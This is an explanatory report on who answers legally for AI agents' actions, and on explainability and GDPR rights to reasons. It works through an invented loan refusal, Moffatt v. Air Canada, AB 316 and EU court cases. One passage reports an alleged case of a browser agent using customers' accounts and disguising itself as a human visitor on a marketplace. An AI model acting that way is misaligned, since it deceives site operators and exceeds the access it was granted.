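# Accountability and explainability duties for organisations that deploy AI agents

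## What do accountability and explainability mean when an AI agent acts?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by choosing and carrying out a series of actions with little step-by-step human direction. Companies and public bodies use agents to answer customers, screen job applications, pay invoices and write software. Because an agent can send an email, move money or change a database record, its mistakes can hurt people outside the organisation that runs it. Those people, and the authorities that protect them, usually want to know who answers for a mistake and why it happened. Accountability concerns who must answer, to whom, and with what possible consequences. Explainability is the degree to which someone can give the reasons for a system's output or action in terms a given audience understands. An organisation can have one without the other. For example, a lender may accept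 that it must answer for refusing a loan but be unable to say why its agent refused it.

### How an agent works

Most current agents are built around a large language model, a statistical model that learns from vast amounts of text and produces more of it. On its own, such a model can only reply. The ICO, the United Kingdom's data protection regulator, explained in a January 2026 report that the model becomes an agent when developers connect it to tools such as databases, memory and operating systems. The ICO excluded chatbots without outside tools from its report, though some people call those agents too.

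An AI agent works in a loop. Someone gives it a goal, and the model breaks the goal into smaller tasks. The model then issues a tool call, which is a request to outside software such as a payment service or an email account. The software returns a result, and the model uses it, along with what came before, to pick the next step. The loop ends when the model treats the goal as met or a limit stops it. Many models also write text for their own use along the way, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought.

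An agent's trajectory is the full sequence of inputs, reasoning, tool calls, results and actions in one task. *From Features to Actions* (2026) writes it as s₀, a₀, o₀, s₁, a₁, o₁ and so on, where s is the agent's internal state, a is an action and o is what the agent observes afterwards. A conventional credit-scoring model is simpler because it maps one input x to one output y = f(x).

The term "agent" has no settled definition. The EU AI Act, the Union's general law on AI, does not define it. In *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, the European Commission says the term is used inconsistently but holds that the Act's rules for AI systems and general-purpose models still cover agents. *Mind the Gap* (Osmond and Jego, 2026) compared eleven definitions from public bodies and industry and found technical inaccuracies in every one. In *Can we create a clear understanding of what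 agentic AI is* (2026), the OECD reserves the term "agentic AI" for several agents that work together.

*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) offers probably the most usable test of whether a system is an agent, because it is based on what the system does. An agent plans, calls outside tools, carries out intermediate steps without approval for each one, changes things outside itself, and adjusts its plan to the results. These are matters of degree, and agents range from those that need a person's confirmation for every action to those that need none.

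### The parties, and an invented loan application

The provider is the organisation that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system under its own authority. Both definitions follow the European Commission's published text of the AI Act, *Article 3*. Someone who lets an agent book a family holiday is not a deployer, because the Act excludes personal, non-professional use. A bank that builds an agent for its own branches is both provider and deployer. There can also be more than one provider. Nannini and colleagues point out that the company that provides the language model and the company that builds an agent on top of it may be different legal entities with different obligations.

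Article 3 does not define "user" or "affected person", although its definition of AI literacy mentions affected persons. The European Parliament's negotiating text, in the copy kept by Digital Policy Alert, did define "affected person", but the final list of definitions omits it. In ordinary usage, the user is whoever operates the agent or converses with it. An affected person is someone for whom the system's decisions or actions have consequences, even if that person never uses the system or knows that it exists.

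The following case is invented. A lender uses an agent to handle small consumer loans. A software company built the agent on another company's language model. In June an applicant asks for €4,000 through the lender's website. Her old job ended on 31 March and her new one began the next day. The agent takes twelve steps:

1. It reads the application form, on which she describes herself as employed.
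2. It plans the checks it will make.
3. It fetches her credit file.
4. It queries the last six months of her bank transactions.
5. It asks a sub-agent, a second agent with one narrow task, to check her employment.
6. It reads the sub-agent's reply, that her job ended on 31 March, and records her as unemployed.
7. It sets her monthly income to zero.
8. It calculates what repayments she can afford.
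9. It sends the figures to the lender's scoring model, which returns a low score.
10. It compares the score with the lender's rules.
11. It enters a refusal in the lender's records.
12. It emails the refusal to the applicant.

The sub-agent's reply was true but incomplete. The salary from her new employer was already in the transactions the agent had fetched at step 4. Everything after step 6 follows correctly from a false premise. No employee looks at the application before the email goes out, so the refusal is an automated decision, meaning one that has legal or similarly significant effects and involves no meaningful human judgement.

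### Accountability as a relation

Writers use "accountability" for almost any good quality of an institution. Cranefield and Oren (2026), in *Designing for Accountable Agents*, cite a review of 217 articles on non-governmental organisations that found 113 distinct conceptions of it. A narrower definition from public administration is more useful here. Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), treats accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament or an audit office. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Novelli, Taddeo and Floridi (2023), in *Accountability in artificial intelligence*, apply much the same structure to AI and name the power to interrogate as one of accountability's preconditions.

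Scholars disagree about whether the last element is necessary. Some consider reporting, justification and debate enough, but Bovens argues that without at least the possibility of consequences, the actor is only volunteering information. He avoids the word "sanction" because an ombudsman with no power to punish can still be very good at getting redress. Cranefield and Oren cite four remedies for failures of public services, all of which fit the loan example: the lender could reassess the application, pay for the harm, accept a penalty, or change the agent so that the mistake does not recur.

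The definition fits easily when the lender is the actor and a data protection authority is the forum. The applicant is in a weaker position. If the refusal comes from an address that accepts no replies and she has nowhere to complain, she has received only information. A route to a regulator changes that, even if the regulator imposes all the penalties, because on Bovens's account the forum that asks the questions need not be the body that imposes the consequences.

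The lender is still the actor when it uses an AI agent, because a fine has no effect on a program that owns nothing and the applicant needs someone who can reopen her case. But Cranefield and Oren think that software can at least take part in accountability. In their fictional earthquake-relief operation, a human operator questions a supply robot about a late delivery and learns that it had a rule against requesting a new mapping flight unless its map was at least a day old. The operator then changes the rule. A lender would welcome an agent that it could question like this, provided the answers were true, since it has to build its own account partly from those answers.

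The lender will not find that easy, because several parties contributed to the refusal: the model's developer, the agent's builder, whoever wrote the lending rules, and the manager who decided that nobody needed to read refusals. Bovens discusses this as the problem of many hands. Courts and regulators often avoid it by holding the whole organisation to account instead of looking for a guilty individual. Bovens also describes a difficulty for the actor being held to account, the problem of many eyes. A data protection authority, a financial supervisor and a court may each want different information from the lender and judge the lender by different standards.

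Some neighbouring ideas need keeping apart from accountability:

- **Responsibility** can mean a duty to perform a task, or having caused a result. The engineer who designed the sub-agent's terse replies may be responsible in the causal sense, yet the applicant will never call that engineer to account. Nor does causing a failure always make someone blameworthy.
- **Liability** is the legal obligation to compensate for harm or to bear a penalty. A lender can pay compensation without explaining anything, and it can explain everything and owe nothing.
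- **Transparency** means that information is available. Bovens regards it as a precondition of accountability that falls short of the real thing, because no particular forum need ever examine what the organisation publishes. A lender that posts a description of its agent online has been transparent, but nobody has yet asked it a question.
- **Control** is broader than accountability and can operate in advance. A cap on the sums an agent may lend restrains the agent without anyone having to justify anything.

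### What counts as an explanation

A duty to explain is of little use if the actor cannot carry it out. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn et al., 2021), a report for the US standards agency NIST, defines an explanation broadly as the evidence, support or reasoning related to a system's output or process. It adds two tests of quality, that the intended audience should understand the explanation and that the explanation should correctly reflect how the system reached its result. This correctness is also called faithfulness, the degree to which a stated explanation reports what actually caused the output or action.

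An explanation's clarity and accuracy can conflict. One of the report's examples is a tornado warning, which almost everyone understands but which leaves out why forecasters issued it. The agent's complete log would be more accurate, but most loan applicants would not understand it.

Phillips and colleagues also separate the accuracy of an explanation from the accuracy of the decision. In the loan example, suppose the applicant has a job, but the lender writes that it refused her because its system had recorded her as unemployed. The decision was wrong, but the explanation is accurate, and she can see what to dispute. If the lender had written only that she did not meet its affordability criteria, that would also have been true, but she would not have known what to dispute.

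Explanations also differ in what they explain. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi, in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist* (2017), distinguish an explanation of how a system works in general from an explanation of a specific decision. Before the applicant applies, the lender can tell her only that its agent compares income with repayments. It can tell her that the agent put her income at zero only after the agent has decided. Computer scientists similarly distinguish global explanations, which cover a whole model, from local ones, which cover a single output or a small set of outputs.

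The ICO's *What goes into an explanation?* draws a different distinction, between process-based and outcome-based explanations. The page is part of *Explaining decisions made with AI*, guidance from the ICO and The Alan Turing Institute that the ICO is reviewing after a 2025 change in UK data law. A process-based explanation shows that the organisation governed its system well in design and use, while an outcome-based explanation gives the reasoning behind a particular result in everyday language. For the lender, the first would cover how often it tests its agent on people with irregular work histories, and the second would cover the false entry at step 6. An organisation can easily offer one in place of the other, but the lender could have an impeccable testing programme and still have refused this applicant for no good reason.

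### Who asks, and what they would ask about the refusal

*Addressing Explainability of Generative AI using SMILE* (2026) lists data scientists, business owners, insurers, advocacy groups, regulators and end users among those who want explanations from AI systems. For accountability, three audiences matter most. The affected person needs an explanation to contest a decision, the regulator or court needs one to verify the deployer's account, and the deployer needs one to correct its system.

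Different audiences need different accounts, but the accounts should rest on the same facts. *Who Are You Explaining To?* (2026) describes one way to do this for single predictions. A structured file holds the evidence about each case, and software uses that file to write a narrative for each audience, varying the wording and emphasis.

*Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (2026), which draws on Miller's survey of the research, treats explanation as a conversation and lets the recipient judge whether an explanation is good enough. This seems right as a test of understanding, but it cannot be the only test, because a fluent but false explanation might satisfy the recipient completely.

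She would probably first ask what information about her the agent relied on and where it came from. The ICO notes that people who know which data went into a decision can challenge it if some of the data was wrong or the system left out something relevant, and both happened here. She might also ask what would have had to be different for the lender to approve the loan, which a counterfactual explanation would tell her. She would also want to know who can review her application.

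A regulator has less reason to take the lender's word for any of this. According to a passage quoted in SCL's *Automated decisions based on profiling*, a data protection authority that suspects an organisation's account is wrong can have the organisation demonstrate how its system processes personal data. So the regulator would ask whether the records support the lender's account, and whether the lender was entitled to read six months of bank transactions. It would also ask whether the agent refused other people who had just changed jobs, and whether the lender ever tested for that. A court would usually focus more on the single case, and ask whether the refusal breached a duty to the applicant and what evidence proves it.

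The lender has the most technical question to answer, namely which component and which step of the agent's trajectory caused the bad result. Engineers call this task failure attribution. The ICO warns that understanding an agent's reasoning may require investigating logs intensively. The lender would have to establish whether the fault lay in the sub-agent's incomplete reply, the agent's reading of it, or the failure to instruct either of them to look for a new employer. It would also want to know why nothing compared the salary found at step 4 with the entry made at step 6, and how many earlier applicants it had refused for the same reason.

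## Who is legally answerable for what an AI agent does?

The applicant may want to sue someone for what went wrong at the lender, but cannot sue the agent. Only a legal person (a human being, a company or another body that the law recognises) can owe a duty, appear as a defendant or pay damages. AI agents are not legal persons, and they cannot own property or make contracts in their own right (Solicitors Journal). US law treats an AI system as property. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) compares this with the law on animals, under which the victim sues the owner or keeper. Idaho and Utah have denied AI personhood by statute.

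A claim therefore needs a legal basis for holding some person or company responsible for what the agent did. Several exist, but each has gaps. The Solicitors Journal found no court case that directly addresses AI agents, so much of what follows is lawyers' reasoning from older cases about simpler machines.

### Contract

In *Thornton v Shoe Lane Parking* (1971), an English case about an automatic car park, the contract was between the motorist and the operator, and the machine was only the means of making it. The US E-SIGN Act of 2000 takes a similar approach. Its definition of an "electronic agent" covers a computer program that starts an action or responds to a message without a person reviewing it at the time. The law firm Baker McKenzie thinks this is broad enough to include modern AI agents. Under the Act, nobody can escape a contract solely because an electronic agent made it, provided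 that the agent's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind. Courts are left to decide when an action is attributable, which is the harder question.

Courts would probably borrow from the law on human agents, which recognises two kinds of authority. Actual authority is what the principal, the person for whom the agent acts, has permitted. Apparent authority is what the principal's words or conduct lead an outsider reasonably to believe it has permitted. Suppose a furniture shop authorises its AI agent to approve refunds of up to €100, and the agent promises a customer €300. The agent had no actual authority to do so. But the shop presented the agent on its website as customer service and told nobody about the limit, so the customer has a good argument from apparent authority. The analogy with human agents works here because both tests depend on what the principal did, not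 on whether the agent has a mind.

It works less well when the outcome depends on what somebody knew. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a failure in a cryptocurrency exchange's systems led trading programs to make deals at about 250 times the market rate, and the exchange argued that the contracts rested on a mistake. The majority of Singapore's Court of Appeal looked to the programmer's state of mind when writing the program, which was possible because the program was deterministic, meaning it followed fixed rules. An agent built on a language model may decide the terms of a deal only when it makes the deal, and perhaps no programmer ever considered that kind of deal.

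None of this helps the loan applicant much. The lender turned her down, so she has no loan agreement to enforce, and she has no contract with the software company or the model's developer.

### Negligence, and whether an agent is like an employee

Someone without a contract usually turns to negligence. The applicant would have to show that the defendant owed her a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused her a foreseeable loss. The carelessness has to be a person's or a company's, so a court would ask whether the lender was careless in letting this agent refuse people, in testing it, or in leaving it unsupervised, not whether the agent was careless in reading the sub-agent's reply.

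She has a decent case on that point, since people often change jobs and a test with a few such applicants might well have exposed the fault. She would find it harder to establish a duty of care, because courts in many legal systems are reluctant to compensate purely financial loss in negligence. If the lender had tested its agent thoroughly and still missed the fault, she would probably lose.

If a human clerk had negligently caused the same harm, the lender's own care would not matter, because an employer is vicariously liable for the wrongs its employees commit in the course of their work. English law probably does not treat an AI agent as an employee for this purpose. *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* (Lavy, Munden and colleagues, July 2026) is a non-binding statement published by the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT), an industry-led group. According to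 the Solicitors Journal's account of the statement, vicarious liability is difficult to apply directly to AI. The doctrine makes one person answer for another person's wrong, and software is not a person. An employer may still be vicariously liable when an employee does harm by using AI at work. So a company that replaces its clerks with agents could be liable for fewer mistakes than before, which seems odd.

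English law has a partial remedy in non-delegable duties, which an organisation cannot discharge by giving the work to someone else. Mills & Reeve, a law firm, reports that the UKJT added a discussion of them after consultation. An NHS trust, for example, cannot escape liability for a defective AI diagnostic tool by blaming the developer, although it may then seek a contribution from the developer. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* mentions another such duty, the employer's duty to provide a safe system of work. These duties exist only in particular relationships, and the relationship between a lender and someone who wants a small loan is not obviously one of them.

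The comparison with a human helper is also harder to sustain when an agent acts for its user on other companies' websites. Baker McKenzie describes a US case in which a large online marketplace sued the developer of a browser agent that had used customers' accounts and, the marketplace alleged, disguised itself as a human visitor. The developer argued that the user's permission to be on the site extended to the agent. The district court rejected that argument at a preliminary stage and ordered the developer to stop the agent's activity on the site, but the order is on hold pending an appeal.

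Some commentators compare AI agents with animals. In common law countries, the owner of a domesticated animal is typically liable only if at fault or aware that the animal is dangerous, whereas the keeper of a wild animal may be strictly liable, which means that no fault has to be proved. A narrow, predictable tool might resemble a domesticated animal, and an agent with wide permissions a wild one. Singapore's technology regulator discussed strict liability in a May 2026 paper on AI agents but reached no firm conclusion. Strict liability would give victims more certainty, but critics object that it treats careful and careless deployers alike and could discourage companies from using agents at all.

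### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The best-known ruling in this area concerns a small refund that Air Canada's chatbot led a customer to expect. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day, Moffatt visited the airline's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. The chatbot replied that a passenger who had already travelled could claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. It also linked to a page with the opposite rule, that the airline would not consider requests after travel. Moffatt bought full-price tickets, applied for the reduction within the week, and exchanged emails with the airline over the winter. In February 2023 an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the two sides could not agree on a refund.

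The case went to the Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims in British Columbia. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, tribunal member Rivers (2024) noted that the airline never explained why. He took the argument to imply that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity", and called this a remarkable submission. Others have since attributed the phrase to Air Canada, but it is Rivers's paraphrase of the airline's argument.

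The argument failed because the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website, and the airline was responsible for all the information there, whether it came from a static page or a chatbot. On negligent misrepresentation, Rivers found that the airline owed Moffatt a duty of care as a customer, that the chatbot's answer was misleading, and that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make it accurate. Rivers also found that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the answer, because a customer has no reason to know that one part of a website is more trustworthy than another.

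Rivers treated the chatbot as part of the website, so the false statement was the airline's own and he did not need to rely on vicarious liability. This approach may favour claimants more than the employee analogy, under which a company could argue that its agent had acted outside its job.

Air Canada had to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars: $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in tribunal fees. (Two slips of arithmetic in the decision seem to have cost Moffatt a further $20.)

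This ruling is weak support for any general rule, and it does not bind other courts. Moffatt had no lawyer, an employee represented the airline, and Rivers decided the case on written submissions. The airline relied on its contract terms without filing them, and it gave no information about what kind of chatbot it used. Nobody therefore tested whether a system's autonomy should matter, and this chatbot only gave information and did not make bookings. Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, a message to fellow private-law scholars, called it a low-level decision with rather superficial analysis. Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, saw an incremental step from earlier cases about pre-programmed tools. Both seem right. The decision shows that a tribunal may readily reject the defence that "the software did it", but a better-prepared defendant with a more autonomous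 system could present a harder case.

### Consumer law and the UK regulators

In the UK, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can enforce consumer law without waiting for a customer to sue. The CMA explains in *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) that a business is responsible for what its AI agent does in the same way as for what an employee does, even if another company designed or supplies the agent. The CMA can fine a business up to 10% of its worldwide turnover, and the business may also have to compensate customers.

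So the employee analogy, which English negligence law struggles to accommodate, is the starting point in consumer law. The CMA also explains what it expects in practice. Businesses should:

- tell customers that they are dealing with AI where that might affect their decisions
- test an agent before deployment, or check that the supplier has done so
- have someone with appropriate experience review its work regularly
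- fix problems quickly, especially where the agent deals with many people or with vulnerable ones.

One of the CMA's examples is a refund agent that sometimes ignores the shop's extended returns policy. The shop should catch this by reviewing the agent's exchanges with customers, and change the agent's prompts or workflow. The guidance gives the CMA's reading of the law, and a court could disagree with it.

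On 30 October 2026 the CMA and the data protection, financial and communications regulators, which work together as the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), issued a statement on agents that consumers use for themselves. DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026) describes how existing legal frameworks apply to these agents and how the regulators will cooperate as use of these agents grows. It does not announce a new liability regime. Loosemore (2026), a former UK government digital official, summarises the message in the blog post *Latest Agentic Score* as a reminder that the law still applies, not least to companies offering agents to consumers. Earlier that month, ICO official Richard Nevinson had put it more bluntly, saying that "autonomy is not an excuse for poor compliance" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns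 to AI agents*).

The four regulators followed up on 16 November with a letter to ministers, complaining that companies had not consistently approached them early or openly. Loosemore complains that, as far as he knows, no senior government figure has published a position on agents that use public services on a citizen's behalf, where a mistake might mean someone loses a benefit and consumer law may not be much help.

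### California's AB 316

In California, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not assert as a defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This rule comes from Assembly Bill 316 and is now section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code. The law firm Baker Botts notes that the bill took effect on 1 January 2026.

Under the section, a defendant may still raise any other affirmative defence, including evidence about causation or foreseeability, and may present evidence that someone else was partly or wholly at fault. Legislators added this language after two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, objected that courts might read the bill as excluding all evidence about how an AI system behaved. Plaintiffs must still establish every element of their claims, as the Senate Judiciary Committee noted in *AB 316* (2025),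 its analysis of an earlier version of the bill.

AB 316 may not change much yet. Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 316* (2025) reports no known case of a defendant winning with the autonomy defence. Its one example of an attempt is *Moffatt*, taken from a press report that attributed Rivers's paraphrase to the airline. The bill's supporters wanted to rule out the defence before a company spent years litigating it.

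The drafting of AB 316 also creates a difficulty, because it bars one defence but allows a very similar one. If the loan applicant sued in California, the lender could not argue that its agent had acted on its own, but it could argue that nobody could have foreseen what the agent would do. The second argument is often the one that matters in negligence. The lender could also blame the software company, which could blame the model's developer. AB 316 stops all of them from blaming the software, but it does not decide how they should share the damages.

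### Developer, provider, deployer and user

The table shows where each of these parties stands in the loan example and how a claim would probably reach it.

| Party | In the loan example | Likely route for a claim |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The company that trained the language model | Negligence, if it should have foreseen the harm |
| Provider | The software company that built the agent | Its contract with the lender; negligence in design or testing |
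| Deployer | The lender | Consumer law; negligence in choosing, testing or supervising the agent |
| User | An employee who operates the agent | The employee's own misuse, usually with the employer liable too |

A&O Shearman reads the UKJT statement as meaning that liability for negligence is more likely to fall on application developers and deployers than on the companies behind the underlying models, unless contracts move the risk. Users can also bear part of the loss. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, quotes the UKJT on contributory negligence, which reduces a claimant's damages but never cancels them. It might apply to a commercial user who ignored the system's warnings or failed to step in when errors first appeared.

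Contracts can shift the cost through warranties (promises about quality), indemnities (promises to cover another party's losses) and caps on liability. Suppose the software company has promised to cover the lender's losses up to €1 million, but its own contract with the model developer caps recovery at €100,000. If a flaw in the model costs the lender €1 million, the software company loses €900,000. A&O Shearman calls this position the "squeezed middle". These contracts settle who finally bears the loss, but the applicant is not a party to them, and they generally do not take away her right to sue whoever wronged her.

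A US lawsuit, *Mobley v. Workday*, tests whether a claimant can sue a tool's vendor instead of the organisation that deployed it. Derek Mobley applied for more than a hundred jobs with employers that used Workday's recruitment software, and was rejected every time. He sued Workday, not the employers, alleging that its screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability. US anti-discrimination law covers employers and their agents, meaning those who act on their behalf. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin, of the federal court for the Northern District of California, allowed Mobley to proceed with the claim that Workday was such an agent. Mobley alleged that employers had delegated a traditional part of hiring to Workday, which was deciding whom to reject and whom to advance. On that reasoning, a company that only sells spreadsheets to employers would not be liable as their agent, because the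 employers still decide whom to reject.

In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed the age claim to proceed as a collective action for applicants aged 40 and over. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminates, which Workday denies. But the theory matters for AI agents because the more of a job a vendor's product takes over, the more the vendor looks like the employer's agent. Under the theory, applicants can sue the vendor as well as the employer.

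### The responsibility gap and the nearest human

An older philosophical worry lies behind these doctrines. Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that we can fairly hold people responsible for a machine only if they can know how it will behave and control it. A machine that learns from experience may behave in ways that neither its maker nor its operator could have predicted. It would then be unfair to hold either of them responsible, and the machine cannot be held responsible either, so nobody is. Most of today's agents do not keep learning in quite this way, but their behaviour is hard to predict for other reasons.

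Mukherjee and Chang think multi-agent systems widen the gap. In their example, someone asks an agent for a report on market trends, and the agent launches sub-agents that copy large amounts of copyrighted material. The sub-agents cannot be defendants. The user gave a lawful and very general instruction, did not know about the copying, and could not practically supervise it. The developer can reply that it sells a general-purpose tool with many lawful uses. Each defence is reasonable, but together they may leave the copyright owner with no one to sue.

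However, the law has long held people liable for what they cannot fully control. Mukherjee and Chang themselves describe how Roman law made masters liable for their slaves' business dealings, in full if the slave had acted on the master's orders, and otherwise up to the value of the fund the slave managed. Modern law holds companies liable for their employees and keepers for their animals. In *Liability for AI Agents*, Herbosch (2025) argues that tort law, the law of civil wrongs, needs targeted refinement rather than an overhaul. Courts already deal with uncertain causes, for instance in medical cases where nobody can be sure whether a treatment would have changed a patient's recovery.

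For civil liability, the reply seems stronger than the original argument. Matthias asks for the ability to predict what the machine will do, but negligence usually requires only that the general kind of harm was foreseeable. It is enough that the lender could have foreseen that an agent checking employment might wrongly record somebody as unemployed, even if it did not foresee the false entry at step 6. The gap is more serious where the law requires knowledge or intent, as in many crimes and some forms of copyright liability, because the defendant's ignorance can then rule out liability entirely.

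In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when a complex automated system fails, blame tends to land on the nearest human operator, who may have had little control over it. The operator absorbs the blame and protects the system and its builders' reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the impact to protect the driver. Her cases include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France Flight 447.

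Suppose the lender responds to the complaint by having an employee approve each of its 300 daily refusals. The employee will miss some errors. The lender would usually still be liable in law, but it might dismiss the employee and leave the agent unchanged. The CMA's advice to keep a human in the loop is sensible, but it can create this kind of job if the business gives the reviewer too little time or information. The UKJT's point about users who fail to intervene carries a similar risk, especially when an agent takes twelve steps in the time a person needs to read one.

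### Do model developers escape too easily?

Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified* (2026) reports the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's conclusion that developers of general-purpose models will not usually be liable for unforeseeable downstream harms. *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026) finds fundamental gaps in liability for AI agents, especially the liability of model developers.

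The complaint has merit. A developer usually knows far more about its model's weaknesses than a lender could discover, and it is often the only party able to correct them. The same flaw can also affect thousands of businesses at once. Each may lose too little to justify a lawsuit and may have signed a contract that caps what it can recover. A developer that pays for little of the damage has less reason to prevent it.

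However, a developer of a general-purpose model cannot know every use that others will find for it. In the loan example, the lender decided that an agent should refuse people without review, and the software company decided that a sub-agent's terse reply was enough proof of unemployment. Making the model's developer pay would remove some of the pressure on the two companies best placed to prevent a repetition. The Solicitors Journal adds that heavy liability at this stage could slow the improvements that make errors rarer. Developers are not immune from liability, though. AB 316 names them alongside those who modify or use AI, deployers may be able to seek contributions from them, and in some cases they can face product liability claims, which can succeed without proof of fault.

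The present arrangement seems about right when the fault lies in a badly designed workflow like the lender's. It looks much weaker when the fault lies in the model, for example if it tends to ignore instructions to stop for every customer. A deployer that has paid the victim could in principle recover the money from the developer, but it would first have to show that the model caused the harm, and not the deployer's own prompts, tools or data. That may be impossible for a small lender that can barely read the log and has no access to the model's internals.

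## When does data protection law give a person a right to reasons?

The loan applicant may have no realistic claim for damages, but in the European Union she can still ask the lender why its agent refused her. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, gives her that right even if the lender was not careless and she lost no money. Its duties fall mainly on the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data. Here the controller is the lender, so she should send her request there rather than to the software company or the model's developer.

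### Articles 22 and 15

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a general right not to be subject to automated decisions. Recital 71, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example, so the rule covers the lender's refusal.

An automated decision is lawful under three exceptions: if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. A lender that relies on contract or consent must at least let the applicant obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. Stricter limits apply to sensitive data, such as data about health or trade union membership. An agent that reads six months of bank transactions could easily come across such data.

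Under the Article 15 right of access, anyone can ask a controller for a copy of the data it holds about them. Article 15(1)(h) also requires the controller to disclose whether it makes automated decisions and to provide "meaningful information about the logic involved", as well as the significance and expected consequences of those decisions for the person. Articles 13 and 14 require controllers to provide the same information without a request.

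Article 22 identifies the decisions for which a controller certainly owes this information, and Article 15 entitles a person to what they need to contest one. The word "explanation" appears in neither article, only in recital 71, which lists an explanation of the decision among the suitable safeguards. Recitals help courts interpret a law but create no rights by themselves.

### The dispute of 2017

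Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi concluded in 2017 that the GDPR did not give people a right to an explanation of a specific decision. The European Parliament had wanted to put such a right in the binding text, but the final version left it in a non-binding recital, and they believed this was deliberate. They also pointed out that Articles 13 and 14 apply when a controller collects data, before there is any decision to explain. Article 15 uses the same words, so they thought it probably required only a general description of the system.

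Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied the same year in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation*. They argued that information is meaningful only if it makes sense to the person who receives it, who usually has no technical training, and that it should at least enable her to use her other rights, such as the right to contest a decision. They also doubted that general and specific explanations differ much. If a system follows fixed rules, anyone who knows the rules and the inputs can work out why it produced a particular result.

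This last argument is weaker for AI agents. Even if the lender accurately described its agent in general terms, and the applicant compared that description with her application form, she would not discover that the agent had recorded her as unemployed. The agent chose which checks to make and how to interpret the replies while handling her case, so she needs an explanation of that particular run.

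### SCHUFA: when a score counts as the decision

The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, interpreted Article 22 in *SCHUFA Holding* (C-634/21, December 2023). SCHUFA is a German company that supplies credit scores. After a lender refused a loan application, the applicant asked SCHUFA about the score behind the refusal. SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It argued that the lender had made the decision.

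The Court disagreed, holding that producing a score automatically is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on the score when it makes, carries out or ends a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led to refusal in almost every consumer loan application. The Court was concerned about a gap in protection if only the lender's refusal counted as the decision. The scoring company would then owe no explanation, and the lender could not give one because it did not know how the score was produced.

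The Court also read Article 22 as a prohibition with exceptions, so a controller needs a lawful ground for automated decisions even if nobody objects.

### The €10 phone contract

The case that largely settled the 2017 dispute began when a mobile phone operator refused to sign or extend a €10-a-month contract with an Austrian customer, known as CK. The credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria (D&B) had used an automated assessment and found her not creditworthy enough.

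CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered D&B to give her meaningful information about the logic involved. D&B went to court, claiming that trade secrecy excused it from telling her more, but lost in October 2019. It had given CK a score and stated that certain socio-demographic data had "equal weighting", which did not let her understand how it had reached the score.

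The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that D&B had done enough, although the company had disclosed nothing more since CK won. CK challenged that decision in Vienna's Administrative Court, which appointed an expert. The expert thought D&B should disclose CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value it had assigned her for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The expert also thought D&B should list the scores that the same calculation had produced in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

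The Vienna court also noticed that the information D&B had sent CK contradicted the assessment that led to the refusal. The information showed very good credit standing, but the assessment had treated her as unable to afford €10 a month, so D&B had apparently explained a different calculation from the one used to refuse her.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (27 February 2025), the Court of Justice of the EU found in Article 15(1)(h) "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the decision-making mechanism works and of the result it produced (paragraph 57). The Court reasoned that people cannot properly contest a decision if they do not understand the reasons for it. The ruling is close to what Selbst and Powles had argued, though Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi were right that Article 22 itself contains no such right.

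Paragraphs 58 to 61 require the controller to describe the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the person's data, concisely and intelligibly, so that she can understand which of her data it used. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, and the complexity of the processing does not relieve the controller of this duty. So the formula on the expert's list could not have served as CK's explanation, although it might have helped a court to check one.

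In paragraph 62, the Court suggested a simpler way to explain profiling like D&B's. The Vienna court could find it sufficient for D&B to give CK a counterfactual explanation, telling her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. The Court did not say that this would always be enough.

CK was entitled to see the credit profile that D&B had actually used. D&B also had to explain why that profile contradicted the result it had sent her.

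Under paragraphs 74 to 76 of the judgment, a controller that wants to withhold information to protect trade secrets or other people's data must give it to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. An Austrian provision that generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret was therefore incompatible with the GDPR. A controller cannot settle the matter just by claiming secrecy, but the remedy is slow. More than five years passed between CK's win in 2019 and the judgment, after which the case still had to go back to Vienna.

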